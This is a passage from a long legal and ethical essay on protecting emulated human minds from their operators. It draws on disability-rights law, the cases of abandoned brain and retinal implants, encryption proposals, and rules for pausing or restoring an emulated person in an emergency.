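Where prevention fails, the English doctrine offers a partial remedy because it does not require proof of an edit. A court could presume that undue influence produced any contract with Lena that favored the operator. To collect for the 80-hour week, the operator would have to produce complete logs, a clean audit and evidence that she had decided elsewhere. An operator that had made its edits impossible to detect would be unable to prove that it had made none. The edited Lena might never complain, so her supporter or a public official would need the power to complain for her, just as anyone in British Columbia can file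 an objection about undue pressure with the Public Guardian and Trustee. The court would deny the operator its profit but let Lena keep whatever she had gained.

This would be hard on honest operators with poor records, and some might refuse to employ the people they run. That would hurt someone who needed the work, but she could keep books for another company, which would have no access to her mind.

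## Control of the hardware and the freedom to leave

Lena could keep books for another company while her old operator continued to run her. General Comment No. 1 lets a person end a support relationship at any time, so Lena can dismiss her supporter with one message. But she cannot dismiss her operator, which is not her supporter, unless another machine is ready to run her. An emulated person who falls out with her operator may lose her life, whereas a man who falls out with the cousin who helps him with his lease loses only an adviser. Because of that risk, she would probably keep quiet about even small complaints.

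Disability law has dealt with a milder form of this problem in institutions, where one organization provides the bed, the meals and the staff who help with decisions.

### Separating the landlord from the helper

Article 19 of the United Nations convention recognizes disabled people's equal right to live in the community. They must be able to choose where and with whom they live, and nobody may oblige them to accept a particular living arrangement. In its interpretation of the article, *General comment No. 5 (2017)*, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities judges a home by who controls daily life there, not by its size. The marks of an institution include a rigid routine, supervision, isolation, and having little say over who provides help. Even an apartment with one tenant can have these marks if the provider's staff decide when she eats and who may visit.

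The Committee also rejects arrangements in which people can get help only by living in the provider's building. Its *Guidelines on deinstitutionalization, including in emergencies* (2022), which followed consultations with more than 500 disabled people, count a home as an institution if one provider packages housing and support together. People leaving institutions should be able to sign a binding lease or buy a home, and the organizations that ran the institutions should not control the new housing, so that a tenant can dismiss her helper without losing her apartment.

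By the same reasoning, the company that runs Lena should not also employ or advise her. A hosting company would sell her computer time and a separate accounting firm would buy her work, so she would keep running if she quit her job. The host could still pause or edit her, but it would have much less motive to abuse that power, because it would no longer gain $2,000 a week by making her want to work 80 hours.

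General Comment No. 5 tells states to bar directors and managers of residential institutions from becoming residents' guardians. Rusi Stanev needed permission to leave his care home from its director, who was also his guardian. The comment also warns against "satellite" homes, which look like ordinary apartments but remain tied to an institution. If an operator offered to move Lena to its own subsidiary, the subsidiary would be a satellite home in this sense.

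In its 2022 guidelines, the Committee says that states must never treat living in an institution as a "choice", which is awkward for a model based on choice. Lena might want her employer to run her, perhaps because it charged less. The Committee explains that an institution may be the only home a resident knows, and that people who have not been allowed to make their own decisions may at first feel uneasy about leaving. An operator could go further and edit Lena to feel that way. A legislature could let her choose to be run by her employer, but only after she had lived on an independent machine for some months.

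The Committee considers the right to choose one's residence immediately binding, while states may develop support services gradually. A disabled woman can therefore have the right to leave a group home but find no assistant to help her live elsewhere. The guidelines do not accept this as a reason to keep institutions open. Lena would be worse off if no other host existed, because she could not stay with a friend for even one night.

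### Two companies that stopped supporting their implants

Some people already depend on a company's device for the way their brains or senses work. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes the case of Rita Leggett, an Australian who had severe epilepsy from early childhood. In November 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne laid a strip of 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain for a trial run by NeuroVista, a Seattle company. A device in her chest sent the recordings to a unit she carried. After it had recorded about half a dozen seizures, researchers adjusted a prediction program to her brain, and a red light then came on about fifteen minutes before a seizure. This gave her time to take a drug, and she stopped having seizures. She later said that the device "became me."

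NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher who interviewed Leggett, says she and her husband tried to buy the device and offered to remortgage their house. She was the last person in the trial to have it removed. Accounts of how the company treated her differ. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she was grateful that people sympathized and let her keep the implant as long as possible, whereas the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* describes a forced removal. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years and reports lasting trauma after the device was removed.

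Leggett's experience was not typical, since the device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated hers, which flashed for as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that she had not known she was having. She felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her complaints seriously, and was enormously relieved when it was removed. Galvin needed a way to get rid of the device. Lena wants to leave her operator and go on running, so she would be in the same position as Leggett, who needed a way to keep the device without the company.

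Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications relevant to removing neural devices. Medical complications, most often infection, came up in 83 of them, and the patient's autonomy in only 12. Removal can be distressing and dangerous, and a few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died after doctors removed their brain stimulators. Some authors use the term "forced explantation" because patients who are told that removal is medically necessary may not feel able to influence the decision. The evidence on psychological harm is limited because few of the studies had assessed patients' mental health before implantation.

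Users of retinal implants from Second Sight, a Californian company, kept their devices but lost the company's support. More than 350 blind people had received the implants. In the later model, the Argus II, a camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor that the user wore, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina so that the user saw patches of light and dark. The company gave up the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris interviewed users for *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022). Ross Doerr's doctors wanted him to have an MRI scan, but he could not get the help he needed from the company to find out whether it was safe with his implant. When Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, broke his processor, the company could not repair it, and he had to find a replacement through other contacts.

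### What the law gave them

Leggett could presumably have refused the operation, because surgeons need a patient's consent. But NeuroVista would not have been there to help if the battery had then run out, a wire had broken or the site had become infected. The law protected her from unwanted surgery but did not guarantee her a working device. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, find a regulatory gap in what sponsors and researchers owe patients with brain-computer interfaces once a trial ends. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, now calls for arrangements for participants who still need a treatment that helped them. But it is a code of ethics, and a company with no money could not comply with it.

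Second Sight's implant, the Argus II, was an approved product rather than an experimental one. The US Food and Drug Administration had considered whether it was safe and would probably help people, but approval did not oblige the company to support the implant for as long as anyone used it. Even a user with a good legal claim would have had to collect from a company close to collapse.

Okun, Marjenin and other doctors, engineers and ethicists have since tried to define when a company has abandoned a patient. Their definition, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, includes failing to provide medical, technical or financial support during the device's labeled lifetime. That time limit is reasonable for a device that wears out and that doctors can replace. For an emulated person, it would let the operator set a date in the contract after which it could lawfully let her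 die.

Cassinadri and Ienca argue that "neurorights" provide ethical and perhaps legal grounds for maintaining devices that support the mind. Neurorights apply human rights principles to brain technology, and include mental privacy and mental integrity (freedom from unwanted interference with one's mind). Cassinadri and Ienca rely partly on the theory that a device can be part of its user's mind. Many philosophers reject that theory for notebooks and phones, and could reject it for Leggett's warning light. The argument is easier to make for an emulated person, since the computer produces all her thoughts.

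In November 2025, UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?*, the Recommendation asks states to prevent coercive control, unlawful surveillance and manipulation. It also highlights the risks of using neurotechnology at work, where an employer's power may make consent meaningless. Lena's lawyer could cite it against an employer that made reading her thoughts a condition of her job. But the Recommendation does not bind states, and these protections concern the misuse of devices. Leggett was harmed by losing a device when NeuroVista became insolvent, which no declaration of rights could have prevented.

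A duty to prepare for failure would have helped more. The law could require a company to pay into a maintenance fund and leave its designs, software and spare parts with an independent body before implanting anyone. It could similarly require an operator to name another host that would take over if the operator went bankrupt, and to pay that host in advance for the first year.

### Owning the machine

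In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that emulated persons should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He also called for strict privacy protection and suggested that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help.

Ownership would matter most if the operator went bankrupt. Its creditors could sell its computers, but not one that Lena owned. Her own creditors might try to seize it, so the law should exempt it, as many countries exempt the tools a debtor needs for work. Whether such rights can be enforced also affects everyone else. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that brain emulation would be comparatively safe if property rights in computing time were enforceable, and more likely to destabilize international politics if computing time were easy to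 steal.

The implant cases show that ownership may achieve little by itself. Argus II users had the device in their own eyes and still could not get it repaired. Lena's machine would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and a network connection, and it would probably stand in somebody else's building, where the owner could cut the power.

Encryption would deal with another part of the problem, the operator's ability to read and edit Lena. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the computer scientist Paul Christiano describes how this might work. A technique called obfuscation scrambles a program so that a computer can still run it correctly but the computer's owner cannot tell how it works. Lena and a small simulated home would go into one scrambled program, where she could talk privately with her supporter, decide which messages to receive, and pause herself.

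The owner of the computer could still stop the program, start a second copy, or keep restoring Lena to an earlier state until she agreed to a proposal. Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret key and a counter:

1. The device signs each message that reaches Lena, together with the counter's current number.
2. It then raises the number by one and never lowers it.
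3. Lena's program accepts a message only if the signature is genuine and the number is the next one she expects.

If the operator restores Lena to message 500 after the device has reached 900, her program waits for message 501. The device can no longer sign that message, so the restored Lena does not run. A snapshot from before she had this protection would still be dangerous, because the operator could set up the same protection separately for several copies.

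Christiano estimated that obfuscation slowed a program down by a factor of around ten billion, so one second of thought would take more than 300 years. A faster design would obfuscate only a small controller and run most of the program under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. He thought this and other improvements might eventually reduce the factor to 2, but that 10 or even 10,000 was also plausible. Suppose running Lena without encryption costs $5 an hour, day and night, and she sells her bookkeeping directly to clients at $40 an hour.

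| Computing needed | Cost per week | Hours of work to pay for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No encryption | $840 | 21 |
| Twice as much | $1,680 | 42 |
| Ten times as much | $8,400 | 210, more than the 168 hours in a week |

Lena earns $1,200 a week working her preferred 30 hours. She could afford to live on that without encryption, but with it she would have to work 12 hours more than she wants, even at the most optimistic factor. Encryption would also keep an auditor out unless she granted access. It might be practical for a rich emulated person long before it could protect the others.

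### Agencies that compete to protect her

Legislators, judges, police officers and engineers would have to put Sandberg's proposal into effect. Chomanski objects that they are the same kinds of people as operators. If we distrust operators because most people put their own interests first, we have the same reason to distrust an inspector who hopes for a job with the company he inspects. Inspectors may also know too little to help. Chomanski cites research that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research participants.

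Chomanski would rather make protection profitable. Emulated persons would presumably earn money and spend some of it on security. Lena might pay an agency $50 a week to check on her treatment and take her host to court over any mistreatment. If the agency neglected her, she could hire another. Rival agencies would look for badly protected people as potential customers, and might watch for unusual electricity use to find secret laboratories. He also suggests letting emulated persons choose their citizenship at will, so that countries would compete for their taxes by offering better conditions.

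This would work best for someone who earns a good income and can move freely. It would do less for Tomas, a hypothetical emulated man who had himself scanned at 80 and does no paid work. He has nothing to offer an agency, and no country would gain tax revenue by admitting him. Chomanski accepts that competition would probably fail emulated animals, which cannot make contracts, so he proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule would help Tomas, but it would also give those outsiders a financial interest in his abuse, a drawback Chomanski acknowledges.

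Disability policy has a better way to give people without earnings some power as customers. General Comment No. 5 calls for public funding of personal assistance that the disabled person controls. She hires the assistants or chooses among providers, and can take the money elsewhere. With such a protection budget, Tomas would be worth as much to an agency as Lena. But a government would have to raise the taxes and pay out the budgets honestly, so even with competition among agencies, he would still depend on public officials.

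An operator that refused to let Lena go would cause more trouble. In a normal move, the old host would pause her, send her file to the new host, and delete its own copy after the new host had checked that the file was complete. For Lena the move would take no time. If the old host refused to send the file, a rival agency could not collect her without a court order and police to enforce it, however good the terms it offered her. That would bring back the officials Chomanski distrusts. An agency with its own armed staff would not need them, but Lena would then depend on the agency's good character. The operator could also bribe the agency, and could easily outbid her $50 because it stood to gain $2,000 a week from the 80-hour edit.

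Storing a recent snapshot with an independent body would protect her if the operator went bankrupt or its building burned down. It would not free her from an operator that kept her running against her will, because starting the snapshot would create a second woman who was free while the first was still running on the operator's hardware.

Christiano's counter could help here. He notes that a trusted third party could do the signing instead of a device on the operator's premises. If the operator defied a court order to release Lena, the third party could stop signing the operator's messages. She would stop there and resume elsewhere from her last snapshot, losing whatever had happened since. The operator could no longer get any work out of her, so it would lose its reason to hold her. But the third party could also stop Lena whenever it liked. To limit that power, the law could divide the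 signing key among three independent organizations and let any two of them sign, so that no single one could stop her or help the operator keep her.

Dividing power in this way partly answers Chomanski's objection. Nobody has to be especially trustworthy if an abuser would need to corrupt several unconnected parties. The agencies Chomanski proposes would also be safer if none of them controlled the hardware.

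Free choice of citizenship has further problems. Article 18 of the convention guarantees disabled people an equal right to change nationality and to leave any country, but it does not oblige another country to let them in. Countries might compete for operators, who own the data centers and would probably pay more tax than the people inside them. Shipowners can already register their ships in countries with low taxes and weak labor rules. An emulated person could be a citizen of a country with excellent legal protections but run on a machine in a country that lacks them.

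### Why a kind operator is not enough

Suppose none of these protections exists, but Lena's operator is kind. It never edits or pauses her without asking, and it would help her move if she wanted to. Republican philosophers would say she is still not free, although on one common view she is, because nobody interferes with her. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination: a person is free if nobody can interfere with her at will, whether or not anyone does. The standard example of someone who lacks this freedom is a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes but could stop him at any time.

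In Chomanski's example, Balthasar has sole control over a child's mind and life. Chomanski would permit this in a perfectly just world. On Pettit's account, the child would be unfree even there, because Balthasar would decide every day not to use the controls and the child would have no say in it.

Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could rule over his neighbors but prefers to be left alone. If there is no chance that he will change, it is hard to see what his neighbors cannot do. This objection is strong if the giant's character is certain, but a company's character is never certain. If the chance that Lena's operator goes bankrupt, changes owners or turns greedy is only 1% a year, the chance that none of these happens in 70 years is about 49% (0.99^70).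 Someone who cares only about actual interference should therefore also want limits on the operator's power.

Dependence would affect Lena even if nothing went wrong. She might laugh at the manager's jokes or put off asking for a week's leave because she could not risk being disliked. If the company promised never to edit her, she would still depend on it to keep the promise. A kind operator could do more for her by giving up its power over her. It could give the keys needed for any edit to people she had chosen, and sign a contract that let her move at a day's notice.

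Republicans apply the same test to the state. Citizens must be able to contest what officials do, or the officials become new masters. Chomanski doubts that voters would contest officials' actions on behalf of emulated persons, since most people know little about even basic policy. That worry is greatest if emulated persons cannot vote or sue. With full legal capacity they could do both, although a small minority would still lose most elections and have to rely mainly on the courts.

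### Who pays for running her

The free or nearly free support that General Comment No. 1 requires would probably include only the running time Lena needs to make decisions with her supporter. If that took ten hours a week, the state would owe her $50 of the $840 it costs to run her each week. She would need another source for the remaining $790, which pays for the rest of her running time.

Other rights could cover part of it. Article 20 of the convention requires states to make mobility aids and other devices available at an affordable cost, but not for free, and a computer that runs a whole mind is not much like a mobility aid. Article 28 recognizes a right to an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing. Running time fits better there, since an emulated person needs it much as other people need food. But states may fulfil that right gradually, and adults who are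 able to work usually pay for their own food. Under Article 28, the state would therefore owe Lena help if she lost her job, and it would owe Tomas a basic allowance.

Whoever has a person scanned could also pay her running costs in advance. At $840 a week, Lena costs $43,680 a year. If a fund earned 3% a year after inflation and computing costs stayed the same, it would need about $1.46 million to run her indefinitely. If the cost of running her fell by 10% a year, $336,000 would be enough. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that the maker of such a mind has a duty to support it. Their view supports charging an operator that creates people in order to employ them. Someone who arranges her own scan could pay for herself, though most people could not afford this unless the state helped.

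The fund should belong to the emulated person and go with her when she moves. If the operator held it, she would have to leave behind the money for her living expenses. An operator might also claim that she owed it the price of the scan and could not leave until she had worked off the debt. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids imprisoning people merely because they cannot meet a contractual obligation, and a legislature could apply the same principle to stop an operator from keeping her over a debt. The operator could still sue her for the money after she left.

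Under the Committee's 2022 guidelines, people leaving institutions should immediately receive a package that includes cash, food vouchers, communication devices and information about services. For Lena, the equivalent would be a few months of prepaid running time, a working connection to her supporter, and a list of other hosts with their prices.

Public funding would need a rule about copies. If every running person were entitled to an allowance, an operator could make a thousand copies of Tomas and collect a thousand allowances for hosting them. Refusing to pay would punish the copies, who had done nothing wrong. The state should instead require anyone who makes a copy to put up the full endowment first, and it should recover the money from operators who evade the rule.

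## Emergencies and decisions made as a last resort

Even with a maintenance fund to keep her running, Lena might need somebody to act for her in an emergency, because she could not answer or because following her answer would kill her. Lawyers disagree about how Article 12 applies to such cases more than about any other part of it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that states must respect disabled adults' decisions even in a crisis, and that forced treatment violates both Article 12 and their right to be free from torture. It allows others to act on the best interpretation of a person's will only when nobody can find out what that will is. Critics think a state must sometimes be able to override a clear refusal.

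### A man who refuses insulin

Imagine a man called Marcus, who is 29 and has injected insulin every day since he developed type 1 diabetes at 14. During an episode of psychosis he comes to believe that his pharmacy has replaced the insulin with poison, and he stops taking it. When his brother gets him to a hospital, he is vomiting and breathing fast. Without insulin he will probably die within a day or two. He says clearly that nobody may inject him, but also that he does not want to die. He has never written an advance directive.

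A supporter of the Committee's view would first point out that the staff could still open a sealed vial in front of him, send for insulin from another pharmacy, or ask his brother to give the injection. If he demands to go home, *Supported Decision Making in the Prevention of Compulsory Interventions in Mental Health* recommends finding out whether he refuses all help or would accept a less restrictive kind. A doctor who is allowed to use force has less reason to spend the evening looking for alternatives.

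The Committee's supporters can also point to history. *An end to coercion* notes that psychiatrists have used their powers over patients to suppress political dissent, that patients in their custody have suffered sexual and physical abuse, and that there is little clinical evidence for involuntary institutionalization. Powers meant for rare cases also come to be used more widely. In *A.-M.V. v. Finland* (2017), a man with an intellectual disability wanted to move to the far north to live with his former foster parents. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a decision that stopped him, although nobody's life was at stake.

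If persuasion fails and Marcus still refuses at midnight, the Committee's rule forbids the injection. Once he loses consciousness, his doctors could argue that the best interpretation of his will is that he wants insulin, since he took it for fifteen years and said he did not want to die. But they would then have waited until he was close to death to give him what he needed hours earlier. Or his brother could argue at midnight that Marcus is refusing poison, not insulin, so an injection would respect his will. That reading is plausible, but it lets someone else overrule what Marcus says and deny having done so.

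*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* (Duffy, 2023) collects critics' objections that best interpretation is opaque, easy to manipulate, and really substitute decision-making under another name. This is one of the critics' best points, because if the law openly lets someone decide for Marcus, he can at least appeal the decision. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* (Finnerty and Laing, 2022) reports a similar warning that a ban on substitute decision-making may simply leave it unregulated.

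Duffy argues that human rights depend on one another and that none automatically outranks the rest. Governments long treated disability as a matter of welfare, and she thinks the Committee has over-corrected by putting legal capacity above rights such as health. One of her examples is Alex, who has an intellectual disability and has been terrified of dentists since he was abused as a child. Without treatment he will lose all his teeth and live mostly on pureed food, though good food is one of his great pleasures. He seems to think his teeth will heal by themselves. Another example is Jess, who is 76 and has advanced dementia. She does not object when her son locks her in the laundry under the house, where police find her malnourished and soiled.

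The police could free Jess under laws against neglect and false imprisonment that protect everyone, but someone may still have to decide for her where she lives next. Duffy would allow substitute decision-makers only as a last resort, for a limited time and on limited matters. She does not explain how to balance conflicting rights, and she leaves out involuntary psychiatric treatment because experts dispute which treatments work. Her case for substitute decisions is therefore stronger for insulin, whose benefit is certain, than for months of antipsychotic drugs.

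Other critics raise legal objections. According to Finnerty and Laing, Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the Committee's reading threatens disabled people's rights to health, justice, liberty and life. John Dawson objects that criminal courts already judge what is in people's minds. In Marcus's case, a court could not excuse him for attacking his pharmacist without considering his delusion. The Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, points out that paragraph 4 requires respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences", and the right to life is among those rights.

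The critics are right about Marcus at midnight. He wants to live, but he is mistaken about what is in the vial, and acting on that mistake could kill him. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, by contrast, knows what she is refusing and does so because of her values. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed an official to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Marcus's case is harder because he has heard the truth and does not believe it. Still, the argument justifies keeping him on an insulin drip overnight, but it does not justify a long stay in a locked ward.

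Ontario's law separates some of these powers. Law, Stergiopoulos and colleagues explain in *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves* (2025) that detaining a psychiatric patient there does not authorize anyone to treat him. If he has the mental capacity to decide about a drug, he can refuse it even while detained. If he does not, a substitute decides but must follow any relevant wishes he expressed when he had capacity, and he can appeal to an independent board. The 11 Toronto clinicians they interviewed thought the public guardian's office was more likely than relatives to side with doctors. The sample is small and from one hospital, but it suggests that a public official may be a weak check on professionals.

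### Proposals between the two positions

Some reformers have tried to preserve everyone's legal capacity while allowing others to act for them. *A New Paradigm for Protecting Autonomy and the Right to Legal Capacity* (Bach and Kerzner, 2010) proposed three ways of exercising that capacity. People could decide independently or with supporters who understand their wishes. If nobody could discern a person's current will well enough to guide a decision, a facilitator would act. A tribunal could appoint the facilitator, or the person could name one in advance.

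A facilitator must follow what is known of the person's earlier wishes, and may consider best interests only if too little is known. Nobody would declare the person legally incapable. If someone needed a facilitator because they had no friends who understood them, the state would have to help them form such relationships. Bach and Kerzner designed this status for people in a coma, for example, and it suits them well. It suits Marcus less well because he is expressing himself clearly. A facilitator whom a tribunal appointed against the person's wishes would also count as a substitute decision-maker under the Committee's 2018 wording.

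Matthé Scholten and the psychiatrist Jakov Gather proposed a combined model in 2018. Staff first support the patient and then assess his mental capacity with that support in place. He decides if he has capacity, and otherwise a substitute decides according to his directive or what he would probably have wanted. Under this model, Marcus's brother could consent to the insulin because Marcus had always taken it. The model gives a clear answer in the hard case, but it depends on the kind of functional test that the Committee rejects.

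Another approach is to apply the same test to everyone, whatever the cause of the difficulty. *Mental health law and the UN Convention on the rights of persons* defends such a "fusion law", which would replace separate rules for psychiatric patients. A diabetic who is confused by low blood sugar and pushes away a glucose drip would come under the same rule as Marcus. Northern Ireland passed a law of this kind in 2016, although its test still requires that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain caused the difficulty. The Committee could reply that the burden would still fall mostly on disabled people, which is a good reason to monitor how officials use the rule but hardly a reason to reject it and let both men die.

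*A Key, Not a Straitjacket* (2020) accepts a complete ban on psychiatric coercion as the goal, but recommends interim laws with deadlines for reaching it. *Legal Capacity and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (Loper and Petersen, 2021) argues that the Committee's criticism of partial reforms has led governments such as Hong Kong's to avoid reform altogether, and suggests Ireland's law as a model. Ireland has since appointed far more representatives than chosen supporters, so gradual reform may stall. A legislature writing rules for emulated persons would have no guardianship system to phase out, and could limit exceptions to a few narrow ones from the start.

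### Wishes and confinement in English law

In England, Marcus's doctors would apply the Mental Capacity Act, which requires them to take all practicable steps to help him decide before they conclude that he cannot. Craigie, Alley and colleagues (2025), in *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, reviewed 40 documents that explain how to give such help. Most treated support as a way to reach mental capacity, and if it fails, somebody else decides. Some recent proposals would continue support even then, so that the substitute's decision centers on the person's wishes. Craigie and colleagues call this combination a dualistic model. They also found gaps in the guidance on mental health, which Marcus's doctors would need.

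On June 2, 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave wishes more weight in a different kind of case, one about whether someone who lacks the mental capacity to decide where to live can still consent to confinement. The answer matters because the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal procedure and access to a court whenever the state deprives someone of liberty. Under the court's 2014 ruling in *Cheshire West*, a person who lacked mental capacity was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave.

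The seven judges unanimously overruled that decision. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a person can validly consent through her wishes and feelings if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. Courts must also consider the whole situation, including the purpose of the restrictions and how normal the home is. Courts must not infer consent if there is serious doubt about how she feels.

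*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) describes how the judges reconsidered the situation of MEG, one of the women in the 2014 case. She lived in a small public care home, took tranquilizers, and was sometimes physically restrained. The judges now found that she had not been deprived of liberty, because she was happy there and the restrictions were for her care. They gave compliance less weight where sedatives might suppress objections, but did not think MEG's tranquilizers had done so.

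The ruling resembles Article 12 in respecting the wishes of people who fail a test of mental capacity. But a contented resident may now lose the independent checks that came with a deprivation of liberty. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reprints passages in which the judges acknowledged how hard it can be to tell whether a disabled person agrees or objects to restrictions.

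This rule would be dangerous for an emulated person, because her operator could edit her to be happy where she was. A court could treat the edit like a sedative, but only if the court knew about the edit. The judges also held that people who cannot leave because of their own condition, such as those in a minimally conscious state, are not deprived of liberty. An operator might argue that an emulated person cannot leave because she has no body. A legislature should therefore give her regular independent review whether or not she seems content.

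### Whether pausing is a mild measure

Doctors cannot stop Marcus's illness while they look for somebody he trusts, but an operator could pause Lena during such a search. A fault in the part of her brain model that regulates fear might leave her in continuous terror and unable to answer questions, and an engineer might need 30 minutes to reach the problem. At ten times normal speed, she would endure five hours of terror before help came. At a tenth of normal speed, she would endure three minutes, while a pause would spare her all of it. No drug works as fast, so a pause is the obvious first step.

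However, a pause helps Lena only if somebody uses the time to find the fault. Otherwise, she will be in the same terror when it ends. A pause also removes the pressure that helps to get people released. A patient in a locked ward can shout, refuse food or telephone his sister, but Lena could not complain while paused. Since storing her file would also cost very little, an operator that feared a lawsuit over the fault could leave her paused. She might wake forty years later to find her sister dead. If nobody ever resumed her, the pause would be as bad for her as deletion.

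The UK judges presumed that a hospital patient who is unconscious during treatment has not been deprived of liberty. But they accepted that a temporarily unconscious prisoner may have been, because guards would stop him from leaving when he woke. A paused emulated person is closer to the prisoner if the operator would refuse to let her go once she was running.

The table proposes rules for three emergencies. The time limits are only suggestions, and all of them run by the outside clock.

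| Emergency | Who could act | Evidence | Time limit | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lena is in extreme distress and cannot answer | The operator for one hour, then her supporter with an independent engineer | Her directive, her failure to respond, records of the fault | 24 hours paused, unless a judge extends it | A judge within 24 hours, and daily after that |
| A faulty update has damaged her | Her supporter with an independent engineer; only a tribunal could order a restoration | What she says now, her directive, tests of the damage | Three days paused while they look for a repair | A hearing before any restoration |
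| She is paused when a decision falls due | Whoever controls the machine must resume her; if nobody can, a person she named in advance | Her recorded wishes | Until she is running | Lena herself, who can cancel the decision |

In the first emergency, the operator may act alone at the start because nobody else is there, but it must tell Lena's supporter immediately and keep a record. If Lena can answer, even with difficulty, her answer should decide whether anyone pauses her. Even extreme grief or anger is not a fault, and without this rule an operator could call a protest "distress" and switch her off.

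The engineer should repair only the fault, without making Lena calmer or less angry with the operator than she was before it. Somebody should then resume her and ask what she wants. If the engineer has found no repair after 24 hours, the judge should move her file out of the operator's control and appoint other engineers, because an automatic restart would return her to terror. *Reframing involuntary treatment as a sentinel event* proposes that hospitals treat every involuntary treatment as a serious incident. Every pause without consent should likewise lead to an investigation of what could have prevented it.

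### Restoring a snapshot

Suppose a faulty update at 2 a.m. scrambles the connections that hold Lena's memories of people. When her sister calls at 9 a.m., Lena does not recognize her. The best solution would be to reverse the update's changes and keep everything Lena has learned since. If that is impossible, the operator could restore her from a snapshot taken at midnight.

Restoring the snapshot would erase nine hours of her memories. People lose as much after a concussion, and their families still consider them the same person. But if the only snapshot were a year old, restoring it would erase a year of friendships and changes of mind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, which can be a matter of degree. On that view, there is no exact number of lost hours at which restoring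 a snapshot stops being treatment and becomes replacing the person.

Lena's own answer is a better guide than the number of hours. If she cannot form any wish and her directive asks for a restoration, it is reasonable to call the restoration treatment. If she says she feels like herself and wants to keep the past year, restoring the old snapshot by force would be replacement, even if the restored woman were healthier and glad of it, because it would end the life of the only Lena now running and start someone who had never lived through that year.

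The hardest case would be if the damage made Lena refuse because of a false belief, such as that the snapshot was a trap. Her refusal would resemble Marcus's, but overriding it would be more serious. Marcus would recover with his memories and could complain about what the doctors did, whereas the restored Lena would not remember refusing, so nobody would be left who could complain from experience. A tribunal should therefore override her only if she would otherwise soon stop functioning altogether and no repair could save her. It should also have the damaged state stored outside the operator's control, as evidence and in case engineers later learn to recover the lost memories from it.

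A faulty scan is different, because there is no healthy emulated person to restore. Suppose an emulated man has had trouble speaking since he was first run, and engineers find that they misread part of the scan. They could build a corrected model from the same images, but it would be a second person. Deleting the first to make room would be like killing a disabled man so that his healthy twin could have his house. The emulated man should get an offer of repair, which he could refuse, and as much support as he needs. The biological person might have asked beforehand for a rebuild if the first attempt went wrong. That request would carry some weight if the first emulation failed within seconds without responding to anything, but not if he had begun to want things for himself.

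### When a decision cannot wait

Suppose the company hosting Lena, an emulated person, is closing on Friday, and its customers must choose a new host by then. She has been paused since Monday because the cooling system failed. An engineer with a working machine could resume her in moments, whereas doctors usually cannot wake a patient from a coma to ask for a decision. Having someone else decide for an emulated person would therefore rarely be a last resort. Someone should run Lena elsewhere long enough for her to read the offers and talk to her supporter.

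If no machine is available to run an emulated person before a legal deadline, a court should extend the deadline. Many legal systems already suspend the time limit for some lawsuits while a person is unable to sue. An operator should never benefit from a deadline that passed while it had the emulated person paused.

If the deadline cannot move, the person Lena named in advance could choose for her, as a facilitator would under Bach and Kerzner's scheme. He should follow her recorded wishes and keep her options open, for example by booking one month with a new host rather than signing a five-year contract. She could cancel the arrangement when she woke. Choosing for Lena is much easier to justify than forcing insulin on Marcus, because the facilitator would not be overruling anything she had said. But some choices, such as whom to marry or vote for, should wait until she wakes.

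### Danger to other people

The convention provides that a disability never justifies depriving someone of liberty. *Mental health law and the UN Convention on the rights of persons* quotes the UN human rights office, which applies this even to laws that allow detention only if the person is also dangerous. A state may still arrest Marcus if he threatens his pharmacist, because it would arrest anyone who did that. But a psychiatrist's belief that people with his diagnosis are dangerous is not grounds for detaining him.

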